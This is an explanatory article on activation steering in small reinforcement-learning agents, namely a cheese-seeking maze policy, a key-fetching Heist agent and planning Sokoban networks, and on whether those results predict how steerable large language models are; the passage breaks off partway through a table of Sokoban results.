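# Whether steering results in small reinforcement-learning policies predict the steerability of large language models

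## What steering is and what a prediction from small agents would have to show

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, don't change, so removing the edit restores the old behaviour. Most research on steering concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, but one of its early successes came from a much smaller network that moves a mouse through a maze. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese it had learned to seek by subtracting one fixed list of numbers from the activations about halfway through the network. They conjectured that equally simple edits could change much more important properties of language models, such as niceness.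 How far a result on a small agent can support such a forecast depends on what "steerable" means and on what there was already reason to expect.

### Networks, policies and language models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and sums them using weights that are the same for every input, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with the input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

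A policy is a network that takes an observation *o* and gives a probability π(*a* | *o*) for each action *a*. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of the blog post, describes the maze policy. It observes a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze and has five actions: up, right, down, left and do nothing. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The team edited the activations at a layer where they form 128 grids of 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers in all.

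A language model takes a piece of text, cut into words or parts of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and running the network again produces text. Formally this makes a language model a policy as well, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture whose layers read from and add to a running sum of activations, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as

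h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where the attention part, Attn, moves information between token positions, h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its share, and the MLP part transforms the activations at each position separately. Every token position has its own activations, so anyone steering a language model must choose positions as well as a layer. The maze network has no persistent stream of this kind.

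The two kinds of network also learn differently. The maze policy was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm made actions that led to reward more probable. Reward came only when the mouse reached the cheese, and individual steps were not labeled right or wrong. In the main phase of its training, a language model learns to predict future tokens from past ones (Paul Riechers, AXRP podcast, episode 36, 2024). This training compares the model's prediction with the correct answer at every token.

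This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Chat models first learn to predict text, but their post-training often includes reinforcement learning. Policies can also be trained without reward. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) uses the Maia chess networks for some of its experiments, and these learned by predicting the moves of human players of a given strength.

### The edit and where the vector comes from

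Steering replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, and α is the coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector applies. A negative α subtracts the vector. The rest of the forward pass then runs on h′ as usual. Mini and colleagues point out that this edit is equivalent to adding a bias term to the layer, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The same formula applies to maze policies and language models, but finding *v* is the difficult part.

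The commonest method is subtraction. One runs the network on two inputs that differ in the feature of interest, records the activations and takes the difference, which gives a contrastive vector. In language models, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a method called Activation Addition does this with a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition generalises it to many pairs, subtracting one average from the other:

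v = (mean of h over inputs that show the behaviour) − (mean of h over inputs that do not)

Averaging across pairs cancels many of the incidental differences within each pair, but not the systematic ones. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions, changing only the chosen answer within each pair. It also shuffles which letter stands for the wanted answer, because otherwise the vector might encode little more than "A rather than B".

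A second method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from the activations whether a concept is present. A linear probe computes σ(w·h), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights *w* to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels. The trained *w* then serves as the steering vector. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, made vectors both ways from the same 50 positive and 50 negative examples. On two of their three models, the probe vectors needed coefficients roughly twenty times larger for comparable effects, so a coefficient can't be interpreted without knowing which vector it multiplies and in which network.

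Subtraction and probing both look for what distinguishes two sets of activations, and neither checks what the activations do to the output. Optimisation by gradient does check. It scores the output, works out which small change to the activations would raise the score, and builds *v* from that. For a language model the score can be the probability of a set of example responses. For a policy, Poupart and colleagues use sequences of actions to which they have attached a new reward, and compute

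v = average of (G_t − b(o_t)) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t)

G_t is the reward that followed the action taken at time t, and b(o_t) is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected from that observation anyway. The last factor is the direction in which to move the activations to make that action more likely. Actions that turned out better than expected thus count towards the vector, and actions that turned out worse count against it. (The formula as given here holds for sequences that the policy itself generated; others need a correcting weight.)

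### The cheese vector by hand

In a follow-up post Turner repeats a worked example from the first one, with the layer shrunk to two activations. The mouse stands on its starting square, at the bottom left. With cheese in the maze the activations are (1, 3), and with the cheese taken out of the same maze they are (0, 2). The cheese vector is the difference:

v = (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

To weaken cheese-seeking, we subtract the vector (1, 1), so α = −1. Suppose the mouse is now in the top-right corner, the cheese is still in the maze, and the activations would normally be (0, 0). The edit changes them to (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the network finishes its forward pass from those values.

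On the starting square, the edit gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), which is exactly what the network computes when there is no cheese. Everything later in the network depends only on these activations, so the policy must act as though the cheese were gone. We therefore learn nothing about the network from the edit's success on that square.

On other squares the guarantee lapses. Write δ(s) for the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is on square s, and s₀ for the starting square. The activations with cheese are then those without cheese plus δ(s), and the edit produces

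h_cheese(s) − δ(s₀) = h_no cheese(s) + [δ(s) − δ(s₀)]

The bracket is zero at the start but may not be zero elsewhere. In the corner, (−1, −1) are the right cheese-free activations only if the cheese makes the same difference there as at the start. So when a vector from one square changes behaviour across the whole maze, either δ varies little from square to square in this network, or the error has little effect on the later layers' output.

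Steering vectors for language models also need to be tested on examples that weren't used to compute them. If a vector is the difference between two prompts' activations, adding it to the subtracted prompt's activations at the same layer and positions just reproduces the other prompt's activations. A vector averaged over many pairs does not reproduce any of them exactly, but it is still likely to look better on those pairs than on new ones. Tan and colleagues therefore keep half of each dataset for testing.

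### Seven properties under one word

Calling a network "steerable" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

1. Some vector works. At least one vector moves at least one behaviour in the intended direction, and does so better than random numbers of similar size. This is a low bar, because a researcher can try many layers and keep the best. Turner reports choosing the layer for the cheese vector in that way.

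2. It works in both directions, so that adding the vector gives more of the behaviour and subtracting it gives less. The maze policy already falls short here: subtracting the cheese vector reduced cheese-seeking, and adding it had no such opposite effect.

3. The effect grows with the coefficient. This can hold only over some range. As Fan and colleagues raise the coefficient, the share of successful outputs first climbs and then drops, because the model stops answering the prompt coherently.

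4. It transfers to inputs other than those that produced it. Transfer comes in degrees, from another square of the same maze to another maze, or from one wording of a prompt to another. Tan and colleagues divide the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of a vector made on the new inputs themselves, so that a score of 1 means nothing was lost.

5. It composes with other vectors, each keeping its own effect. Poupart and colleagues measure the gain from a vector in combination as a fraction of its gain alone, and report the worst case. Turner's interest in composition was partly a matter of counting: *n* vectors that combine cleanly, each either in or out, give 2ⁿ settings of a single network.

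6. It spares other abilities. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates general abilities, such as fluency and benchmark performance, from behaviours close to the target. A model steered to refuse harmful requests should go on answering harmless ones, for example, and it should still do so when the inputs change.

7. It beats simply asking in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two language models. No activation method got a stronger effect than their prompting baseline without also causing more side effects.

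The maze experiments could not have tested the last of these, because the policy takes an image as input and cannot receive instructions. The nearest equivalent is changing the image, though that is very different from giving an instruction. Mini and colleagues found that moving the cheese redirected the mouse more strongly than editing activations to mark a new location.

Summary scores can combine several of the properties. To measure how strongly a model favours the wanted answer, Tan and colleagues take the raw score it gives that answer and subtract the score it gives the other one. They repeat this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line, and define steerability as its slope. Suppose a vector does nothing at negative coefficients and raises the measure by 1, 2 and 3 at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its slope is 1, the same as that of a vector that works evenly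 in both directions at half that strength, although the plotted points would show the difference. Averaging over inputs also hides reversed examples, on which the vector pushes behaviour the wrong way, so Tan and colleagues compute the slope for each input as well.

### When one kind of network is evidence about the other

Finding a property in a small policy supports the claim that language models share it only if the finding is more likely when they do than when they don't. If the cheese vector would have worked on the maze policy whether or not similar vectors work on language models, its success is not evidence that they do.

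Prior expectations therefore matter a good deal, and people misremember them. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that the maze team wrote down predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight and to notice real surprises. Turner, Mini and colleagues credit earlier language-model research on a "truth vector" with inspiring the cheese vector, and they cite Subramani and colleagues, who had changed the style of sentences by adding and subtracting vectors inside a language model. A reader who knew that work in early 2023 already had grounds to expect that some vector would work in some language model. The maze result could add little evidence on that point, but it could add more on transfer and composition, where less was known.

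The prediction also needs a reason why the two kinds of network should behave alike. One possible reason is that neural networks of many architectures represent concepts as directions in activation space, so adding a direction should have a sensible effect in a transformer as well as in a convolutional network. Turner, Mini and colleagues themselves suggested a more limited explanation, that the method may be a neat trick that works where one obvious feature, such as the presence of cheese, drives the decision. The maze result is directly relevant to language models if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it is relevant only to behaviours that depend on a similarly obvious feature, and it is far from clear that honesty is one of them.

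The inference can also run the other way, from language models to small agents, as it did when the truth vector suggested the cheese vector. Probability theory ties the two directions together:

P(B | A) / P(B) = P(A | B) / P(A)

If successful steering in a small policy (A) should multiply one's estimated probability of successful steering in language models (B) by some factor, then B should multiply the estimated probability of A by the same factor, because both factors equal P(A and B) divided by P(A)P(B). Testing language-model steering methods on small policies is therefore a useful check, now that there are many such methods and small policies take little compute to train. Poupart and colleagues tried this on a policy that chooses between two routes across a small grid, and Contrastive Activation Addition, a standard method for language models, barely changed the choice. Because the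 factor is the same in both directions, a failure like that also weakens the argument from small policies to language models, at least for contrastive vectors and for policies that, like this one, respond only to the current observation.

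## Experiments on convolutional agents in mazes

Turner, Mini and colleagues steered a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had already trained. It was one of 15 maze-solving networks with the same design, built to study goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The networks differ in where the cheese could be during training, which for network *n* was anywhere in the top-right *n* × *n* squares. Turner, Mini and colleagues picked the network with *n* = 5, and Turner avoided looking at results from the other 14 so that those networks could serve as a test later.

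Mini and colleagues report that the network played for 200 million time steps in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. An episode ended with a reward of 10 when the mouse reached the cheese. Each maze sits on a 25-by-25 grid, with walls filling the space around smaller mazes. The mazes contain no loops, so only one shortest path joins any two squares.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by for the top-right part of the maze. To find out what decides this, Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. In about 5,200 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances let a simple statistical model predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner matters most, since accuracy falls to 75.9%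 without it. The other two are the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between the same points. Straight-line distance should be irrelevant to an agent that has to walk round the walls, yet leaving it out costs 0.7 of a percentage point, slightly more than leaving out the walking distance. (The two are strongly correlated, so each can partly stand in for the other.)

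So the mouse had at least two destinations before any edits. An edit that turns it away from the cheese only has to make the policy favour something it often does anyway, which is easier than producing a new behaviour.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The edited layer has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive activations track the cheese's location. Setting all of channel 55, their main example, to zero weakened cheese-seeking slightly but reliably, and Turner, Mini and colleagues noticed no other effect on behaviour.

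In a stricter test, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

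The 11% means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. Another measure, the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, gave weaker support:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Cheese location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping those channels disturbed the policy more than swapping unrelated ones did, which would be surprising if they carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the output. They add that an average over squares can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. The second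 point seems right, since the effect was much larger at decision squares, where the mouse has a real choice.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 carries the location of the cheese, writing a false location into it should send the mouse somewhere else. The team chose a target square, found the matching position in the channel's grid and set that one activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. Real cheese normally produces a value of around 0.6, so the edit is roughly nine times as strong as the normal signal. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese, but in some mazes it ignored the target too.

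To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and computed how likely the policy was to walk straight from the start, s₀, to a target square t steps away:

P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1))]^(1/t)

The product is the probability that the mouse makes every correct move in turn. Its t-th root is a typical probability per step, which makes near and distant squares comparable. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels. This difference compounds over a path. A mouse that makes the right move with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

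Real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The 11 channels can influence the mouse, but they account for only part of its cheese-seeking.

How well the edit worked also depended on where the target was. After editing, the path probability was about 0.9 for targets on the route from the start to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route. On average, the edit raised the probability at every distance, but it did not overcome the mouse's tendency to head for the top right. In the comments on the blog post, a team member informally put the success rate at 50% for sending the mouse to the top left and about 14% for the bottom right.

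The blog posts and the paper seem to disagree about maze size. Turner judged from plots of the mouse's movements that it was harder to redirect in small mazes, whereas in the paper the average path probability after editing falls as mazes get larger. Both may be true, because most squares in a small maze are only a few steps from the mouse's usual route, so their path probabilities are high whether or not the edit has any effect.

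### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Unlike the single-activation edit, the cheese vector did not require Turner, Mini and colleagues to find the right channels first. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse walking competently to the top right, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size.

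Each cheese vector was specific to cheese near a particular position, rather than to cheese in general, so it transferred only to some other mazes. A vector computed in maze 0 had no effect in maze 3 but worked in maze 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position as maze 0. In general, a cheese vector worked in a new maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

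For a while the cheese vector was the only steering vector the team had found. Turner had tried and failed to find others in January 2023. When a colleague objected that a general method ought to yield more than one vector, he gave himself a day to find another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the maze's extreme corner. Turner edited a maze to open such a path, recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the original maze's activations. He had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working.

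Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse towards the corner, even in mazes where it would otherwise have settled lower down the right-hand side. The vector also transferred better between mazes than the cheese vector. A vector made in maze 0 worked in maze 2, although in maze 28 the mouse went up and then right without quite reaching the corner. Turner found the transfer surprising because he would have expected information about the goal of reaching the corner to be mixed with information about where that maze's walls are.

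The effect of the coefficient was less predictable, since increasing it sometimes strengthened the steering and sometimes changed little. In some cases the mouse still moved sensibly with ten times the vector added, but at large enough values its action probabilities became meaningless. The vector also had less effect in small mazes. Subtracting it hardly reduced the mouse's tendency to go to the top right, and adding the cheese vector hardly increased cheese-seeking. Turner had no explanation for either asymmetry. Mini and colleagues tuned the coefficients of both vectors and found that plain addition and subtraction worked best.

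Composition was the result that impressed Turner most. With the cheese vector subtracted and the top-right vector added, the mouse ignored the cheese and also went to the corner. A commenter wrote down what exact composition would require. Let *f* be the network's output as a function of the activations *h* at the edited layer, and let *c* and *r* be the cheese and top-right vectors. Then, for coefficients *s* and *t*,

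f(h + s·c + t·r) − f(h) = [f(h + s·c) − f(h)] + [f(h + t·r) − f(h)]

The combined change should equal the sum of the separate changes. The evidence suggests that this roughly holds when *s* is negative, *t* is positive and neither is large. Mini and colleagues are more cautious than the blog post, concluding only that the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere".

The asymmetries also make composition less useful than Turner hoped. He imagined five settings for each vector (strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out), which gives 5ⁿ combinations for *n* vectors. In this network each vector works in only one direction, which leaves at most three settings, so two vectors give at most 9 combinations instead of 25.

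### Fourteen sister networks

These results could have been peculiar to one network. Before examining the other 14, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the cheese vector would visibly work on at least seven of them. He then ran the same analysis on each and reports that the technique worked on all of them, but two of these results are weak evidence. The network with *n* = 1 had only ever found cheese in the corner square and never goes out of its way for it elsewhere, so there is no cheese-seeking to remove. The network with *n* = 2 seldom moves towards the cheese, which made its result ambiguous. The other 12 cases are reasonably clear, though the *n* = 14 network responded less cleanly than the rest.

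This is good evidence that the cheese vector doesn't depend on accidents of a single training run. But Turner judged success by looking at plots rather than by measuring the effect in each network. The 15 networks also share an architecture, a training algorithm and a game, so 12 successes among them are much weaker evidence than 12 successes on unrelated agents would be.

One of the asymmetries was not general. Adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the *n* = 6 network but not in the *n* = 5 network, at least in maze 0. The two networks differ only in whether the cheese could appear in a corner of 36 squares or 25. Any explanation of the asymmetry based on convolutional networks or training by reward in general would have to account for this difference.

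### Whether the edits change what the mouse sees or what it wants

Turner, Mini and colleagues described their results as modifying the network's goals, and they called the cheese-tracking channels a "motivational API". A commenter on the first blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the agent's motivation.

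Grietzer replied that the channels are not interchangeable records of one fact. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. He thought each channel enables a slightly different computation for pursuing cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. He argued that a motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, so changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way of changing the motivation.

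On that definition, the dispute is partly about words. But the commenter also argued that there will be no reliable way to produce a chosen kind of behaviour in a capable agent by editing its beliefs, because such an agent makes complicated plans. A false belief about the cheese sends a mouse to a predictable square, but the effect of a false belief on an agent with many aims and a detailed picture of the world is much harder to foresee. Turner agreed, and said that he was more interested in understanding how motivations form than in controlling agents this way.

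The perceptual reading of the cheese vector has a good deal of support, and the team proposed it themselves. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector makes the later layers respond as if there were no cheese at that location. This would explain why the vector transfers only between mazes with similarly placed cheese, and why adding it does little, since the network already detects the cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the steered mouse with an unsteered mouse in the same maze without cheese. The two behaved alike in mazes 0 and 12 but not in maze 7, so the account is incomplete.

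Another difficulty is that only one of the layers Turner tried gave interesting results. One commenter expected the method to work at every layer up to the point where the network starts to plan, because subtracting the difference at the pixel level would erase the cheese from the picture exactly.

A commenter on the second post, Turner's, gave a similar reading of the top-right vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent scores a destination by its coordinates plus a bonus for cheese:

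score = x + y + 10 · [cheese found]

Suppose the cheese is at (3, 4), which scores 17, and the best square the mouse can reach towards the top right is (10, 6), which scores 16. The mouse goes to the cheese. If an edit makes the network treat (10, 10) as reachable, the mouse heads for that corner instead, because it scores 20, even though the scoring hasn't changed. The vector is the difference between a maze with a path to the corner and one without, so the most natural account is that adding it makes the network represent such a path. This would also explain why subtracting the vector fails, since removing a path that the network doesn't represent should do nothing.

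Another participant objected that the vector might instead represent a quantity the network computes from the path, such as the strength of its attraction to the top right. Subtracting that quantity should still weaken the attraction. The proposed test was to repeat the experiment at a later layer, where it would be more likely to appear.

One of Turner's observations favours the perceptual reading. When he took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse walked competently to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes sit in the centre of the image with walls around them, so their top-right corner is near the middle of a large maze. If the vector represented a desire for the corner, it should have sent the mouse to the corner of whatever maze it was in. Instead, the vector seems to act more like a mark at a fixed place on the image.

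These agents can also misperceive the maze without any editing. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channel 121, whose activations indicate the direction of the cheese. In mazes like those used in training, a total activation above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly upwards from the mouse. In other mazes, the same total was less reliable. The mouse may therefore fail to go to the cheese because it misperceives where the cheese is, rather than because it has a competing goal, and an edit that corrects the signal might look like a change of motive.

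The perceptual reading is less encouraging for the forecast about language models. Making a model act as though its situation were different is a useful kind of control, but a niceness vector would have to change how the model responds to its actual situation.

### An agent that fetches keys in order

A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied the same questions in an agent with several targets. In Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last lock. The network has five convolutional layers instead of 15 and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels.

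The thesis first examines how the network represents its targets. The agent started at the foot of a T-shaped maze and replayed one fixed sequence of moves four times, with only the object at the end of the arm changed. The same channels responded to all four objects, whereas the maze policy, in which the cheese had its own channels, would have suggested separate channels for each object. The channels' average activations rose and fell almost in step across the four replays, with mean correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth, but their level differed between objects. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, did not reveal separate features for separate objects either.

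If the level of activation encodes the target, then shifting the level should change the target. The author added one number, *c*, to every activation in a layer:

h′ = h + c · (1, 1, …, 1)

This is ordinary steering with a vector of ones, so the vector contains no information about keys or gems. The test maze had four arms with one object in each and no locks, so the agent could go to any of them. With no offset, the agent took the blue key 93% of the time. With an offset of +4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, it took the green key 94% of the time and still found its way around the maze. Steering the agent to the red key was harder. The highest rate in that layer was 52%, at an offset of −5.8, perhaps because the agent always collects the red key last in training.

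The other layers showed no common pattern. In the second convolutional layer, the best result for the red key was 75%, at an offset of +0.30, which differs in both sign and size from the best offset in the fourth. The first layer worked best for the gem. An offset there sent the agent to it 50% of the time, compared with 12% in the second layer and 3% in the fourth. The author concedes that it is hard to predict which offset will produce which target.

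Changes in the activations during an episode partly explain this result. The activations are strongly negative in regions the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. A positive offset therefore makes the activations early in the game resemble those from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, and the author offers only a guess.

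A more direct test supports the account. Setting the activations to zero over three arms of the maze, without changing the maze itself, sent the agent to the remaining arm every time. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm completely, whatever object that arm contained. These channels evidently mark a place to go rather than a kind of object.

Contrastive steering, the method behind the cheese vector, did far worse than the uniform offset at choosing which object the agent fetched. One possible reason is that a contrastive vector captures the change in activation at an object's location, while this network's choice depends on activation levels across whole regions of the maze. Single-channel edits, analogous to setting channel 55 to +5.5, could redirect the agent, but most of the successful ones needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's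 normal activations. The paper therefore treats these edits as evidence about what the weights can be made to do, not about how the network normally chooses a target.

In the thesis, a linear probe on the fourth convolutional layer could also identify the current target object with 97.6% accuracy, yet offsets in that layer almost never sent the agent to the gem. Steering towards the gem worked best in the first layer, where the probe did no better than chance. High probe accuracy in a layer is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit there will produce a particular behaviour.

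### Predicting one small agent from another

Someone who knew only the maze results could have correctly predicted that some simple edit would redirect the Heist agent without ruining its ability to navigate. They could also have predicted that single-channel edits would need unnaturally large values, since +5.5 was already about nine times the normal signal in the maze. But they would probably have expected each key to have its own set of channels and a contrastive vector to work well, and both expectations would have been wrong. Nothing in the maze experiments suggested that a uniform offset would work.

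The prediction that succeeded was also the easiest to meet. The Cape Town author tried a range of offsets in several layers, with four possible destinations, and a search that large has a fair chance of finding an edit that works. The 94% for the green key is too high to dismiss as luck, but it is the result at the best setting tried. A forecast that some edit will work is of little use to an engineer unless it also specifies which edit, at which layer and how strong.

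It is hard to say why the method failed to carry over, because the two agents differ in many ways. The Heist network is shallower, was trained on an unlimited number of levels rather than 100,000, and has several targets in a fixed order. The thesis's explanation, the number of targets, is plausible but untested. A cleaner experiment would be to train the 15-layer network on Heist, or the five-layer network on the cheese mazes, and compute contrastive vectors for each.

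The results from the sister networks suggest that the details of steering carry over only between very similar agents. With the same architecture, algorithm and game, the cheese vector worked in nearly every network whose behavior depended on the cheese, but the effect of adding it changed between *n* = 5 and *n* = 6. With a different game and a shallower network, the method no longer worked well. A language model differs from the maze policy more than the Heist agent does in almost every respect. Unless something about language models makes them easier to steer with contrastive vectors, the maze result is much better evidence that some edit will work in them than evidence about which one will.

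## Experiments on recurrent agents that plan in Sokoban

The maze policy computes its activations separately for each image, so an edit at one step doesn't carry over within the network to the next. In an agent with memory, an edit can carry over and affect later moves. The best-studied agents of this kind play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the experiments use levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area.

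Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version in these experiments has three convolutional layers, each with a memory of 32 channels laid out like the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called ticks. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves. Reinforcement learning trains the whole network, which has no built-in simulator for predicting the effects of its moves. Even so, the agent solves more levels when researchers make it stand still for the first few steps, as if it used the time to plan.

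### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a plan in the agent's memory. They labeled every square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the team could assign them only after watching the rest of the game.

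They then trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the memory at that square alone, hence the name 1×1 probes. A probe reads the 32 activations at one square of one layer and has a separate vector of 32 weights for each of the five classes. These 160 weights are too few for the probe to work out a solution to the level itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without detecting any plan. The team therefore used macro F1, which averages performance over the five classes and equals 1 for a perfect probe. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, gives scores above 0.8 for the agent's steps and above 0.86 for the boxes in all three layers. Probes given the board instead of the memory scored about 0.2 for the steps and 0.25 for the boxes. Giving the probes neighbouring squares of the memory as well helped little,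 so the network evidently stores each planned move at the square where it will happen.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 ticks of enforced waiting. When Bush and colleagues blocked a planned route with a wall mid-game, the predicted route changed to go around it.

### Making the agent take the long way

Bush and colleagues then steered the network with these vectors, adding the one for a chosen class to the memory at a chosen square. Adding the "never" vector should make the network leave the square out of its plan, and adding the "down" vector should make it plan a downward move there.

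The team designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which a box can reach its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without an edit, the agent uses the short route. The edit added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. It also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had left that point. The team counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

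| Layer edited | Agent routes: trained probes | Agent routes: random probes | Box routes: trained probes | Box routes: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes, whose vectors the team scaled to a similar size, did surprisingly well. For agent routes in layer 3, five random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. With just two routes available, almost anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. The trained vectors were far more dependable, and their rates in that layer hardly differed from one probe to the next. For box routes, layer 3 gives the clearest evidence that the vector's direction matters. (The 200 levels are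 also less varied than they sound, since they come from 25 designs.)

Bush and colleagues don't directly explain why box routes were harder, but their further experiments suggest one reason. When they left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the agent's route largely by avoiding squares, and relies on this less for box routes. If that is right, the "never" vectors, which are a large part of the edit, have less effect when the target is a box.

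The other reason concerns the layer where a vector is added. The team built another 200 levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved none of them unaided, but solved most when made to wait first. Adding a direction vector could replace the waiting, so the same vectors can improve the agent's play as well as worsen it. In layer 2, the vector for stepping into the corridor worked well, but the vector for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. The network therefore seems to revise its box routes in layer 3, where it could override an earlier edit. That fits the rise from 56.2% to 80.6% across the layers in the table, although the 72.7% in layer 2 shows that earlier edits often survive.

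As with language models, the edits worked best at moderate strength. Adding direction vectors to more squares of the long route helped at low strength but hurt at high strength.

### Single moves in difficult levels

Levels with two prepared routes are a fairly gentle test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tried to change individual moves in a standard set of hard levels. They report that simply adding the probe's vector was not enough there. Instead they used

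h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

where *p* is the probe's vector and h·p is its score for the desired direction. This is the smallest change that raises the score to α. If the score is 4 and α is 30, the edit adds 26, and if the score is already 35, it adds nothing. Plain addition raises the score by the same amount wherever it starts. The team also set the scores for the other directions to zero, to remove the competing plan at that square.

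| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
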